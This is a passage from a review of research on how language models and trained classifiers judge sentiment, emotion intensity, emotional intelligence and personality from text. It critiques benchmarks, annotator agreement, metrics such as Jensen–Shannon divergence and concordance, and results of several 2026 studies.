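One review labelled neutral advises buyers to choose a larger size because the garment is tight, and describes the quality as middling. A reader could reasonably call that mildly negative, but only BERTurk had examples of how these annotators labelled reviews. The researchers also removed numbers, special characters and common function words from the reviews before dividing them into training and test sets. If the general-purpose models received the same stripped text, it may have lacked words such as "but" that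 mark a review as mixed.

Examples in the prompt can show a model some of the labelling conventions it lacks. In *Enhancing Sentiment Classification and Irony Detection in Large Language Models* (2026), a GPT model correctly classified 91% of English film-review sentences as positive or negative, but only 62% of German tweets when neutral was a third option. It recognised about half of the neutral tweets. Adding a few worked examples to the prompt raised its F1 on the neutral class from 64% to 77%, while its F1 on positive tweets hardly changed.

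The Turkish study tested only open-weight models with up to 32 billion parameters, so its result may not hold for larger ones. Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026) found the opposite in *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*. On Setswana tweets with the same three labels, GPT-5 with a few examples had a macro F1 of 62.2%, against 53.6% for the best fine-tuned model. Fine-tuned models depend on how well their original training covered a language and on the number of labelled examples, and Setswana has few resources for either.

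### Aspects and numbers in 2026

Finding aspects is still much harder than choosing one label. *A Controlled Synthetic Benchmark for Educational Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) tested several general-purpose models on 1,000 synthetic reviews about education. GPT-5.2 had an F1 of about 25% for detecting the labelled aspects, and GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GLM-4.6 and Llama 3.3 were within about two points. For the aspects they found, GPT-5.4 and the three models from other companies judged the sentiment correctly 63–66% of the time. The similar scores across four unrelated model families suggest that they shared a difficulty with the benchmark's list of aspects, which they had to apply without examples.

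Examples and tighter control of the output help considerably. In *Prompting Is All You Need*, Hellwig, Donhauser and colleagues (2026) used Gemma 4, a 31-billion-parameter open model from Google, to extract all four parts of each opinion. Models sometimes return words that aren't in the review or invent a category, so the researchers restricted Gemma's output with a formal grammar that allows only phrases from the review and categories from the list.

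A language model writes its answer from left to right, so an early mistake about the aspect can affect the opinion term that follows. To reduce these errors, the researchers ran all 24 possible orders of the four parts, kept the 17 answers in which the model was most confident, and accepted an opinion if more than half of those answers contained it. On one set of restaurant reviews, this raised F1 from 30% to 41% when the model was given no examples.

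On another set, a simpler method that ran one order five times and took a vote reached 52% with 100 examples in the prompt. MvP, an older specialist model trained on hundreds of examples, scored 51%. The paper's conclusion that prompting has closed the gap with fine-tuning is fair for MvP, but Gemma 4 itself scored 57% on the same reviews after fine-tuning. Labelled training data still helped a large model that could already do the task from a prompt.

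The SemEval competition is a broader test because many teams worked on the same data. It received 112 final submissions, and its main track covered reviews and financial reports in six languages. In the first subtask, teams were given the aspects and predicted only valence and arousal. In the second, they also had to identify the aspect and opinion terms, and in the third, the category as well. The organisers provided a baseline from Kimi K2 Thinking, a general-purpose model given one example. The first subtask uses root-mean-square error, which is roughly the typical distance from the labelled scores, with extra weight on large errors, so lower is better. The other two use continuous F1.

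| English task | Winning score | Kimi K2 Thinking | Winning method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores only, restaurants | 1.10 | 2.15 | Trained specialist |
| Scores only, laptops | 1.24 | 2.19 | Trained specialist |
| Terms and scores, restaurants | 0.70 | 0.49 | Gemini 3.0 Pro with retrieved examples |
| Terms and scores, laptops | 0.64 | 0.44 | Gemini 3.0 Pro with retrieved examples |
| Terms, categories and scores, restaurants | 0.65 | 0.37 | Gemini 3.0 Pro with retrieved examples |
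| Terms, categories and scores, laptops | 0.42 | 0.28 | Gemini 3.0 Pro with retrieved examples |

Adding categories lowered the winner's score much more on laptops than on restaurants. Yu and colleagues attribute this to laptops having more categories, many of them rare.

Takoyaki, the team that used Gemini, searched the training set for sentences similar to each test sentence and put them in the prompt with their labels. It repeated this with several search methods, kept the answers that the methods agreed on, and corrected common errors with rules that a language model had derived. Across all languages, Takoyaki won five of the 16 contests that required extraction, as did PAI, a team that used a fine-tuned version of Qwen3-32B. Both teams started from a general-purpose model but relied on the competition's labelled data, so the competition provides little evidence that a general-purpose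 model can match a specialist on structured tasks from instructions alone.

Trained models had a clearer advantage when the task was to predict numbers. *NCL-BU at SemEval-2026 Task 3* (Wu, Rusnachenko and Liang, 2026), one entrant's report, compares GPT-5.2 and two Llama models, each given six examples, with XLM-RoBERTa, a much smaller model that the team fine-tuned. On English restaurant reviews, GPT-5.2 had an error of 1.92 and XLM-RoBERTa had 1.34. On Chinese restaurant reviews, GPT-5.2 had 1.73 and XLM-RoBERTa had 0.67.

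Six examples give a model little information about how annotators used a nine-point scale. Two of the competition's leading teams adjusted their finished predictions to better match the annotators' use of the scale, so differences in scale use probably account for some of GPT-5.2's error too. The comparison also favoured XLM-RoBERTa, which was tested on reviews from the same collection as its training data. Its error rose from 1.11 to 1.46 on the official test, which used laptop reviews from a different source.

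The trained model also misread some reviews. One reviewer recommended skipping a café if the line was long and going down the street to another place for its "insanely good coffee". XLM-RoBERTa gave the first café a valence of 7.4, almost the same as it gave the coffee. The labels were 2.9 for the café and 8.4 for the coffee. Wu and colleagues explain that their model summarised the whole sentence in one set of numbers, so the praise for one place affected the score for the other.

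### Sarcasm

Sarcasm can reverse the polarity of a text. Gosai and colleagues give the example of a reviewer who welcomes "another 3-hour snooze-fest", and they still list sarcasm as an open problem. *RAM-SD* (2026), which proposes a new detection system, describes large language models as the best available sarcasm detectors, but sensitive to prompt wording and weak on cultural nuance.

Recent papers on sarcasm offer little evidence about the strongest current models, because they often test older or smaller ones. *Small Wins Big* (2026) used Llama 3.1, Mistral, Phi 4 and Gemma 3 on text that mixes Hindi and English. *Focus on What You Need* (2026) reports results on social media posts with images. Small Llama and Mistral models that received only the text had about 60% accuracy, and GPT-4V, a 2023 model that also received the image, had 71%. None of these models was given examples.

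GPT-4V erred mostly by labeling posts sarcastic when they weren't. It caught 97% of the sarcastic posts, but only 59% of the posts it flagged were sarcastic. Together with its accuracy, these figures imply that it flagged about two thirds of all posts, when only about 42% were sarcastic. ChatGPT had made the opposite mistake in 2023, when it took many headlines from The Onion for serious news. A model may find too much sarcasm when it is told to look for it in jokey posts with pictures.

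The Nepali test provides indirect evidence of how well a current model handles sarcasm. Its researchers counted severe errors, in which a model labels a negative sentence positive or the reverse, and found that sarcasm often caused them. In one tweet, the writer blamed the prime minister for denying justice to victims and then offered him holiday greetings. NepBERTa classified it as positive in all three of its training runs. Claude Opus 5.5 made severe errors on only 0.4% of sentences, or about two of the 479, so sarcasm rarely made it confuse positive and negative in these tweets. However, the test included only sentences that both annotators had read the same way, which probably excluded the most ambiguous irony.

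### How much room is left

When annotators disagree about a text, a model can't agree with all of them. The two Nepali annotators gave the same three-way label to 65.5% of sentences, excluding "don't know" answers, for a kappa of 0.47. A model could match at most one of them on the other 34.5%, so its average agreement with the two couldn't exceed about 83%. On the five-point scale, the annotators agreed on 49.5% of sentences, which lowers the limit to about 75%.

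The two annotators gave opposite polarities to only 2.4% of sentences. They mostly disagreed about whether a sentence was neutral. One used that label 45% of the time and the other 30%. A classifier trained on one annotator's labels could learn how readily that person chooses "neutral" and score above the limit, but only on that person's labels.

The benchmark avoids this problem by leaving out the disputed sentences. The best models labeled about 89% of the remaining ones correctly, but it's unclear whether that is below human performance or level with it. The annotators must have agreed on some labels by chance, and Baral and colleagues didn't test a third Nepali speaker, who would not have matched all of the shared labels either.

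Agreement also depends on when people label. Abdulmumin and colleagues recorded when each of three students labelled each Setswana tweet. Kappa fell from 0.92 in the first full batch to 0.60 in the last. It was 0.98 when all three students labelled a tweet within a minute, and 0.65 when their labels were more than a day apart. The students' speed and the length of the tweets had almost no relation to agreement. This version of kappa assumes that all labels are equally likely by chance, so these values aren't directly comparable with the Nepali ones.

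The paper attributes the decline partly to fatigue and the pressure of coursework. The labelling tool hid the students' answers from one another, but students who reached the same tweet in the same minute may well have been sitting together and talking. If so, 0.98 overstates how well independent readers agree, and 0.65 might be closer. Either way, part of any model's error on these tweets comes from unstable labels. As in Nepali and Turkish, the main difficulty was deciding which tweets were neutral. The students confused negative with neutral more than three times as often as positive with neutral.

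### Reading a text and predicting from it

*Evaluating Financial Sentiment in the Age of AI* (Bisharat and Hean, 2026) tested both whether models label the sentiment of company news correctly and whether those labels predict anything beyond the text. The labelling test used 2,264 sentences from financial news on which all the expert annotators had agreed. Claude Opus 4.5 labelled 93.6% correctly. Qwen 2.5, an open model with only 3 billion parameters, got 92.1%, which was not significantly different. Several models specialised for finance scored 97% or more, but at least two of them had trained on the same sentences.

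In a test of prediction, language models scored the sentiment of 221 earnings announcements made by 15 large American companies between 2022 and mid-2026. Several models' scores rose with the earnings surprise, the difference between a company's profit and what analysts had forecast. No model's scores, including Claude's, correlated significantly with the share price's movement over the next day.

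A weak link is to be expected, because investors see the figures as well as the words, and companies usually write their announcements in a positive tone. But the test could easily have missed a modest effect. With 221 announcements, a correlation needs to be about 0.13 to reach significance, and a smaller one could still interest a trader. The study also measured returns from the close on the day of the announcement to the next day's close. Large banks such as JPMorgan usually report before the market opens, so their share prices have had a full trading day to react before the measurement begins. The result shows that accurate labels don't guarantee useful predictions, but it doesn't rule out a link between tone and price.

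Sentiment had a clearer relationship with distress in psychotherapy. Faust, Awad and colleagues (2026), in *The Association of Transformer-based Sentiment Analysis with Symptom Distress and Deterioration*, analysed transcripts of 751 online sessions with 94 clients. They used a specialist classifier from 2019 to score each utterance from −2 to 2, then averaged the client's scores over speaking time. Before each session, clients filled in a standard questionnaire about their week. The more negative a client's language was, the higher their symptom distress tended to be (a correlation of −0.34). The therapist's language had almost no correlation with the client's distress (−0.04), which suggests that the client's score reflected more than how gloomy the topic was.

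A correlation of −0.34 means that sentiment accounts for about 12% of the variation in distress. That might help a therapist notice a trend across a caseload, but it is far too weak to estimate one person's distress. The classifier also made obvious mistakes, such as marking as negative a client's remark that recent conversations had "really been eye opening". Averaging over a 50-minute session can cancel many such errors, but a system that judges a single message cannot average them out.

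The questionnaire also sorts clients into alert categories by whether they are improving as expected or are at risk of dropping out or getting worse. Average sentiment differed significantly between the categories. The highest-risk group had the most negative language under one of the questionnaire's two methods for assigning alerts, while the second-highest-risk group did under the other. These alerts come from the clients' answers, so the study didn't test whether sentiment could predict who would later deteriorate.

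## Emotion: which feeling, how strong, and what happens when readers disagree

Sentiment labels put fear and anger in the same negative class, although a frightened customer and an angry one need different replies. Emotion labels separate them, but the writer of a text can still label its emotion differently than a reader does.

*GoEmotions* (Demszky, Movshovitz-Attias and colleagues, 2020) describes an older collection, ISEAR, in which about 3,000 people wrote about emotional events in their own lives, so the labels come from the writers. For the paper's own collection, also called GoEmotions, readers judged which emotions the writer had expressed.

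### How votes become a label

GoEmotions contains 58,009 short English Reddit comments posted between 2005 and January 2019. The 82 raters, all native English speakers from India, chose from 27 emotions and "neutral". They didn't see who wrote a comment or which forum it came from. They could choose several emotions, but only ones they were reasonably confident the writer had expressed. If they weren't certain of any, they were to choose "neutral".

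Three raters judged each comment, and two more joined if the first three had no label in common. Before training a classifier, the researchers deleted every label that only one rater had chosen. If one rater marks a comment as annoyance, another as annoyance and disappointment, and a third as neutral, the final label is annoyance, just as it would be if all three had chosen only annoyance. At least two raters shared a label on 94% of the comments, but three or more shared one on only 31%.

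Some emotions are very rare in the GoEmotions dataset. *Compression of Emotion in Language Model Representations* (2026) counts 12,823 neutral comments and only 39 expressing grief among the 36,308 training comments with a single label. The first classifier trained on GoEmotions had an average F1 of 46%, with 86% on gratitude and zero on grief. Merging the categories into positive, negative, ambiguous and neutral raised the average to 69%. A later fine-tuned model in *Emo Pillars* (2025) reached 55% on the full list of categories.

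Small general-purpose models do badly on this list without being trained on it. Choi and Weber (2026), in *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models*, tested two open models on single-label comments whose raters had agreed. Gemma 2 (9 billion parameters) chose the labelled emotion about 19% of the time, and Mistral (7 billion) about 14%. Always answering "neutral" would be right on 35% of the single-label training comments.

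### What a majority label hides

Suppose 100 people read "Oh great, he's brought the guitar again", and 60 choose annoyance while 40 choose amusement. Two models then label many comments with this same split. One always outputs the majority label, annoyance, while the other chooses at random, outputting annoyance 60% of the time and amusement 40% of the time.

| Measure | Always the majority answer | Answers in the readers' proportions |
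|---|---|---|
| Accuracy against the majority label | 100% | 60% |
| Agreement with a randomly chosen reader | 60% | 52% |
| Distance from the readers' spread (0 is best) | 0.24 | 0 |

The first model has perfect accuracy, but 40 of every 100 readers would choose a different label. It would also give the same label to a comment that 95 of every 100 readers read as annoyed. "Annoyance" is the right choice for a single best guess, but someone deciding whether to reply with a joke or an apology would want to know that the comment could be read either way.

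The last row uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far two distributions are from their average. If *p* is the readers' distribution, *q* is the model's and *m* is the average of the two, the divergence is ½ Σ *p* log₂(*p*/*m*) + ½ Σ *q* log₂(*q*/*m*). It is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they have no emotion in common. Here the readers' distribution is (0.6, 0.4), the first model's is (1, 0) and the average is (0.8, 0.2). The two sums are 0.15 and 0.32, so the divergence is half their total, or 0.24.

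With only three raters, the majority label can be the one that fewer readers would choose. If each rater has a 60% chance of choosing annoyance and a 40% chance of choosing amusement, amusement becomes the majority label 35% of the time. All three raters agree 28% of the time, which makes a comment that divides readers look clear.

### Comparing the spread of answers

*LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues, April 2026) compared the spread of models' answers with that of raters' answers on 2,000 GoEmotions comments. Four general-purpose models labeled each comment 40 times, at four settings of temperature, which controls how random a model's output is. The share of answers naming each emotion served as the model's distribution. A RoBERTa classifier fine-tuned on GoEmotions produced probabilities directly.

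The table gives each model's average divergence from the raters, and the correlation between how much its answers varied on a comment and how much the raters disagreed about that comment.

| Model | Divergence (lower is better) | Correlation with raters' uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 0.30 | 0.47 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.45 | 0.24 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.56 | 0.23 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.58 | 0.22 |
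| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.59 | 0.20 |

The general-purpose models' answers were only weakly related to how much the raters disagreed. The models also did poorly on comments that all the raters had labelled the same way, where their divergence was between 0.31 and 0.56, compared with 0.10 for RoBERTa. This result suggests that the models often missed the labels too, although the paper's title says that language models capture them.

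Different instructions probably explain part of the gap. The raters had definitions and examples, and chose "neutral" when in doubt. The models had only a list of emotion names and were told to select every emotion that applied, or "neutral" if the text expressed no specific emotion. GPT-5.4-mini and Llama chose "neutral" 12 and 14 percentage points less often than the raters did, and every general-purpose model except Qwen chose "disapproval" at least 16 points more often. RoBERTa had learned the raters' habits from thousands of labelled comments.

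RoBERTa may also have trained on some of the test comments. The researchers sampled from all of GoEmotions, about three quarters of which is the standard training set, and do not mention excluding the training comments.

No model could have reached zero divergence, because three to five raters only roughly show how readers in general would divide. In the guitar example, a model that predicted the true 60/40 split would still diverge from panels of three raters by about 0.09 on average. The sample was also unusually hard, since no two raters shared a label in a quarter of its comments, compared with 6% in GoEmotions as a whole.

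Inoshita and colleagues conclude that closing the gap takes fine-tuning, not a larger model. Their results support the claim about fine-tuning better than the claim about size, since all four general-purpose models were small. They also acknowledge that repeated sampling from one model differs from disagreement among people. A more direct test would be to ask a model what share of readers would choose each emotion.

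Qwen led the other three models partly because it overused "neutral", by 16 points. On EmoBank, a collection of sentences with numerical ratings, the models had to rate how a text would make a reader feel. Qwen had the smallest average error because its ratings similarly stayed near the middle of the scale. GPT-5.4-mini made larger errors but was better at telling pleasant sentences from unpleasant ones, with a correlation of 0.67 on valence against Qwen's 0.49.

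The models did best on emotions that people tend to name outright. Their answers correlated with the raters' at 0.63 to 0.76 for gratitude, but at only 0.06 to 0.18 for realization, which few words specifically express. Demszky and colleagues found that human raters also agreed with one another most on gratitude, admiration and amusement, and least on grief and nervousness. A model's low score on nervousness therefore partly reflects the raters' disagreement.

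Some of the mismatch is easy to correct. The researchers used labelled comments to fit a separate adjustment for each emotion, which could, for example, scale down a model's frequent answers of "disapproval". This cut the divergence by 12–14% for three of the models but slightly increased Qwen's, and all four remained far behind RoBERTa.

A model could reproduce the distribution of readers' labels exactly and still miss the label the writer chose. Strangers often missed it when they read the posts that Li, Zhou and colleagues collected.

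### How strong the feeling is

A model's confidence that an emotion is present is different from the strength of the emotion. "I'm slightly annoyed" clearly expresses mild annoyance. "I can't believe you did this" expresses a strong emotion, but it could be fury or delight.

In *Beyond Sentiment Classification*, Fabozzi, Kim and Goetzmann tested intensity separately in May 2026. They had ChatGPT write short conversational phrases and kept 1,177 of them. Two trained raters scored each phrase from 0 to 100 on eight emotions, and their average score became the label.

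The researchers used the concordance correlation coefficient because, unlike an ordinary correlation, it falls when a model scores everything too high. It equals 2*ρσₓσᵧ* / (*σₓ*² + *σᵧ*² + (*μₓ* − *μᵧ*)²), where *ρ* is the ordinary correlation, and the *σ* and *μ* terms are the standard deviations and means of the two sets of scores. If both sets have a standard deviation of 25 and each of the model's scores is 20 points too high, the concordance is 0.76.

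This table gives concordance multiplied by 100 for 295 phrases withheld from training. GPT-4 and the first Mistral model had no training on the task. The last column shows results for the fine-tuned RoBERTa classifier that came closest to the raters' spread in April.

| Emotion | GPT-4 | Mistral 24B | Mistral 24B, fine-tuned | GoEmotions classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 64.7 | 65.8 | 80.2 | 22.6 |
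| Anxiety | 80.2 | 71.1 | 87.1 | – |
| Fear | 57.9 | 58.0 | 80.5 | 56.3 |
| Sadness | 66.0 | 69.3 | 85.5 | 34.1 |
| Disgust | 60.0 | 58.9 | 63.7 | 8.4 |
| Optimism | 78.6 | 83.8 | 91.2 | 8.6 |
| Excitement | 79.1 | 78.5 | 84.4 | 16.6 |
| Surprise | 52.9 | 41.6 | 62.3 | 29.5 |

The classifier did badly because it outputs the probability that an emotion is present, which is a poor substitute for the emotion's strength. The general-purpose models could do the task without examples, and training Mistral on about 700 phrases improved its results on every emotion. GPT-4 dates from 2023, so its scores are weak evidence of how current models perform.

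Fabozzi and colleagues also trained new RoBERTa models to predict the scores, and concluded from the poor results that such models are not flexible enough for the task. It is more likely that the training failed, because their RoBERTa model had a concordance of almost zero even on valence, which a related model predicted fairly well in the SemEval competition.

The results are limited because ChatGPT wrote the phrases. No writer felt the emotions that the raters scored, and generated phrases may show emotion more plainly than human writing does. The labels also reflect only two people's use of the scale.

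### Tests of emotional intelligence

Recognition tasks start from a person's own words. Tests of emotional intelligence usually describe a situation instead, and the test-taker says what someone in it would feel or should do. In one item, an unpleasant supervisor is leaving Alfonso's workplace, and the correct answer is that Alfonso feels relief. Alfonso hasn't written anything, so the test-taker has to know how events usually affect people.

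*EmoBench* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2024) was an early test of this kind for language models. It has 400 questions in English and Chinese that are meant to make the obvious answer wrong. In one, a student gets an F on a hard test from a teacher who uses F, for "full", as the highest mark. Models tended to answer that the student felt disappointed, but the correct answer was pride.

Half of the questions in EmoBench test understanding, and a model has to identify both the emotion and its cause. GPT-4 got 60% of these right in English. It got 76% on the other half, which were about the best thing to do or say. It scored slightly below the human average, which is approximate because only 48 people took part, divided among four combinations of language and task. GPT-4's result is now dated, but researchers still use EmoBench, and *From Emotion Classification to Emotional Reasoning* (2026)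 fine-tunes models to do better on it.

A year later, *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests* (Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro, 2025) reported that six models averaged 81% on five established tests designed for people, compared with 56% for the people in the tests' original validation studies. The models were ChatGPT-4, ChatGPT-o1, Copilot 365, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3, and each took every test ten times.

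| Test | What the test-taker chooses | Models | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| STEU | The emotion someone would feel, or its cause | 78% | 60% |
| GEMOK-Blends | The two emotions in a longer story | 85% | 67% |
| STEM | The most effective action for someone upset | 78% | 52% |
| GECo Regulation | Helpful thoughts about one's own problem at work | 86% | 56% |
| GECo Management | How to deal with another person's emotion at work | 75% | 45% |

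The questions for STEU, GEMOK-Blends and STEM are public, so the models could have seen some of the answers in training. But memorisation is unlikely to explain the whole lead, because it was 30 points on each of the GECo tests, compared with 18 to 26 points on those three.

The human average is less reliable than it looks because most of the people in the original studies were students. When Schlegel and colleagues gave the tests, two of them in shorter versions, to 467 British and American adults, the average was 62%, which narrows the gap but doesn't close it.

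The same adults also took new versions of the tests, written by ChatGPT-4, and averaged 63%. The difference in difficulty from the originals was too small to matter. Writing a question with one good answer and several plausible wrong ones takes some understanding of the subject, so this suggests that ChatGPT-4 had done more than memorise answers. However, it had seen the original questions first, and readers judged 12% of its scenarios highly similar to an original.

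### Strong perception, weak conversation

A model that chooses the right emotion from a list may still reply badly to someone who feels it. In *Emotional intelligence in large language models is fragmented*, Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested both abilities in nine models from 2025. They ran the tests in May 2026 using FACET, a set of 480 items in English and Chinese.

In the recognition tasks, models chose from 62 emotions and had to match the experts' answer exactly. The feeling was fairly open in some items and hidden in others. In one hidden example, a wife who has caught her husband deleting messages from an ex-girlfriend politely offers to leave them to it, and the correct answer is dissatisfaction or anger. GPT-5's accuracy in English fell from 60% on open emotions to 32% on hidden ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model on hidden emotions, got 38%.

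These percentages share the problem of counting only one label as correct. In one workplace item, a senior colleague dismisses a proposal and its author asks, "So do you have any specific suggestions?" Most models chose "grievance", but the experts' answer was aversion or dissatisfaction. Ordinary readers might well disagree about which is right. The study compares models only with one another, so a typical reader might score above or below 38%.

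For the conversation tasks, models replied to people describing their troubles, and Gemini 2.5 Pro judged which of two replies was better. The results were converted into Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players. A higher rating means more wins against strong opponents.

| Model (English) | Recognition and reasoning | Conversation (Elo) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 57.4% | 1041 |
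| GPT-5 | 53.8% | 949 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 53.4% | 1079 |
| Doubao Seed 1.6 | 49.7% | 1080 |
| Grok 4 | 47.1% | 1089 |
| Kimi K2 | 46.9% | 1263 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 44.0% | 1164 |
| GLM-4.5 | 43.7% | 1150 |
| Qwen3 235B | 39.8% | 891 |

GPT-5 ranked second in recognition and reasoning, where Kimi K2 ranked sixth, but in conversation Kimi K2 ranked first and GPT-5 eighth. The rank correlation between the two rankings is about −0.3, and about the same in Chinese. With nine models, that is compatible with no relationship, and it does not support the idea that better perception leads to better replies.

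GPT-5's low rating depends heavily on the judging criteria, which penalised lists and formal advice, and on a scoring method that put long replies at a disadvantage. GPT-5 tended to acknowledge a feeling briefly and then offer a structured menu of solutions. In English, it came last for naturalness and matching the user's tone, but second for helping the user cope. Someone who wants practical help might prefer its replies to those the judge rated highest.

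Gemini, which judged the replies, was also one of the models being compared. It ranked only seventh in English, so its scores were not obviously biased towards its own replies, but they may have been biased towards a style it classed as warm. Lv and colleagues chose it after comparing several candidate judges with professional counsellors. None of the ratings came from the people the replies were meant to comfort.

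### From test questions to real people

A high score on these tests is evidence that a model knows which feelings usually follow from which events, and it needs that knowledge to read people. But the question about Alfonso includes the decisive fact that the supervisor was unpleasant. A real message might say only "So Karen's leaving on Friday", and the reader would have to work out whether that was good news.

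The tests also require one correct answer for everybody. *The Personalization Trap* (2025), which gives models STEU and a reworded STEM together with profiles of imaginary users, states that the correct answers should not vary with the user. But people can respond very differently to the same situation, as Sabour and colleagues acknowledge. For their questions about what to do, they used only situations that every annotator had experienced. This makes the answer key more reliable, but it leaves out cases where a reader has to learn something about the particular person.

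People's scores on such tests are informative partly because they are related to behaviour outside the test. Schlegel and colleagues cite research in which people with more knowledge of emotions came across as warmer and more competent in conflicts at work. But a language model could have the knowledge without the behaviour, and FACET's results are an example of this.

Labels from the writers themselves would make a better test, but studies of real users do not yet cover a broad range of people. Liu and colleagues reviewed 45 papers on tools that use language models to help people track or manage their feelings, and found that the participants were mostly young and connected to universities.

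## Personality: judging a person's traits from what they write

Someone can write one anxious email without being an anxious person, so judging a trait requires either many samples of a person's writing or a text in which they describe how they usually live. Checking the judgement requires something to compare it with, and researchers use the word "personality" for measurements that have little in common.

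The First Impressions labels measure apparent personality, the impression a speaker makes on strangers. A man who mumbles and wears a creased shirt may strike viewers as careless even if he never misses a deadline. Self-reported personality is measured with a questionnaire in which people rate how well statements describe them, and they may adjust their answers to look good.

A model can also fill in a questionnaire about itself. *Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in large language model agents* gave each model the 44-item Big Five Inventory and repeated the measurement 20 times. Such scores involve no judgement of a person, and they may not describe the model well either. *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (2026) reviews studies that found a gap between how models describe themselves and how they behave, even with a questionnaire designed for language models.

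### What 15 seconds of speech leaves out

At an ordinary speaking rate of about 150 words a minute, a 15-second video contains fewer than 40 words. The raters could also see and hear the speaker. If a woman grins and waves her arms while explaining a tax form, viewers will probably rate her as extraverted, but the transcript won't include her grin or gestures.

The low trait scores from 2023 are therefore weak evidence of how well a model could judge someone from a longer text. They also don't measure how well a model's judgments match speakers' views of themselves, because the labels weren't the speakers' own questionnaire answers.

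### From a correlation to a pair of people

Most studies of self-reported personality give the correlation, *r*, between a model's ratings and people's questionnaire scores. A more intuitive measure is how often the model would put two randomly chosen people in the right order, for example by correctly picking the more extraverted one. If the ratings and scores follow a bivariate normal distribution (each is bell-shaped, and they are related along a straight line), the probability is

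½ + arcsin(*r*)/π

with the arcsine in radians. To see why, subtract one person's rating from the other's, and do the same with their questionnaire scores. These two differences also have a correlation of *r*, and the model has the order right when both have the same sign. Now plot the two differences against each other and rescale the plot so that the cloud of possible points is circular. Every direction from the centre is then equally likely. The points where the signs differ fill two opposite wedges, each with an angle of arccos(*r*), so they make up arccos(*r*)/π of the total. Subtracting that from 1 gives the formula.

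A correlation of 0.1 puts 53% of pairs of people in the right order, compared with 50% for guessing. A correlation of 0.3 gives 60%, 0.5 gives 67% and 0.9 gives 86%. Even a correlation that psychologists would consider respectable therefore leaves many pairs in the wrong order.

The formula can also convert accuracy into a correlation. In the August 2023 test by Amin and colleagues, GPT-4 averaged 54% on the personality pairs, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.14, while RoBERTa scored 60%, which corresponds to about 0.30. GPT-4 did best on conscientiousness (57%) and was at chance on neuroticism.

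Some studies sort people into "high" and "low" on a trait instead of reporting a correlation, so models that favour the more common label are again a problem. *Mind Reading or Misreading?* (2025) singles out a study of 155 Czech participants for reporting how often a model was right within each class, which showed how misleading an overall F1 score can be.

### Facebook posts and conversations with a chatbot

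*Large Language Models Can Infer Psychological Dispositions of Social Media Users* (Peters and Matz, 2023) used data from 1,000 adults who had taken a 100-item personality questionnaire through a Facebook app and donated their posts to research. The researchers gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 each person's latest 200 posts, about 3,400 words, in batches of 20. The models rated each batch from 1 to 5 on every trait, with no example ratings in the prompt, and the researchers averaged the results.

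The mean correlation between the models' ratings and the questionnaire scores was 0.27 for GPT-3.5 and 0.31 for GPT-4. Peters and Matz compare their overall average of 0.29 with 0.37 for an earlier model trained on Facebook posts. The earlier model's advantage was modest. With these correlations, the GPT models would correctly pick which of two people scored higher on a trait 59% of the time, and the earlier model 62%. Most of the correlations were close to their highest level well before the models had read all 200 posts.

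The researchers ran every rating three times, and the results agreed closely, with correlations of 0.73 to 0.96 between rounds. A model can evidently be much more consistent than accurate, so getting the same answer again is no reason to trust it.

A chatbot can ask questions instead of relying on what people happened to post. Peters, Cerf and Matz (2024), in *Large Language Models Can Infer Personality from Free-Form User Interactions*, had 566 Americans exchange 15 messages each with a chatbot built on GPT-4. For some participants, the chatbot had instructions to work out their Big Five traits without revealing that it was doing so. For others, its instructions were to get to know the user, or only to be "a helpful assistant". GPT-4 then rated each person from the transcript, and the researchers compared its ratings with the results of a 60-item questionnaire.

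Half of the participants were told to have a natural conversation and half to use the chatbot however they liked. The instructions made no significant difference, so the table averages the two groups' correlations. The last column converts the mean correlation into the share of pairs ranked in the right order.

| Text that GPT-4 read | Openness | Conscientiousness | Extraversion | Agreeableness | Neuroticism | Mean | Pairs |
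|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 Facebook posts | 0.33 | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.29 | 0.31 | 60% |
| Chat, bot secretly assessing traits | 0.41 | 0.35 | 0.54 | 0.36 | 0.55 | 0.44 | 65% |
| Chat, bot getting to know the user | 0.24 | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.24 | 0.22 | 57% |
| Chat, bot as helpful assistant | 0.11 | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 54% |

Asking about the traits doubled the correlation compared with friendly small talk. The figures for single traits are less certain because each of the six combinations of chatbot and user instructions had only about 95 people. For agreeableness, the assessing chatbot's correlation was 0.47 in one group and 0.25 in the other, both with wide margins of error.

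The chatbot that was trying to assess people inferred their traits better from conversations than GPT-4 had from Facebook posts, but the other two chatbots did worse, although the samples and questionnaires also differed. Peters and colleagues' conclusion that conversations allow better inferences than static text therefore holds only for the first chatbot.

A correlation doesn't measure errors that shift everyone's score equally, and in the chat study those errors were large. GPT-4's neuroticism ratings were about 1.6 points below people's own on a five-point scale, and its extraversion ratings were 1.2 points below. On the Facebook posts, however, GPT-4 rated people as more neurotic than they rated themselves. A raw neuroticism score of 2 out of 5 therefore can't be read as low without checking how the model scores similar texts.

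An employer or researcher may not be able to pick out a model's accurate personality judgements by asking how confident it is in each one. In *On the emergent capabilities of ChatGPT 4 to estimate personality traits*, Piastra and Catellani asked ChatGPT-4 for trait scores and, in some versions of the prompt, for its confidence in each score. A plain-language account published by 360info gives the texts as more than 2,400 student essays and the feeds of nearly 300 users of X. According to the summary in *Can LLMs Assess Personality?* (2026), the trait scores correlated with self-reports at roughly 0.25 to 0.40, and the confidence scores aligned poorly with the results.

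### Diaries, interviews and a conflict between two 2026 studies

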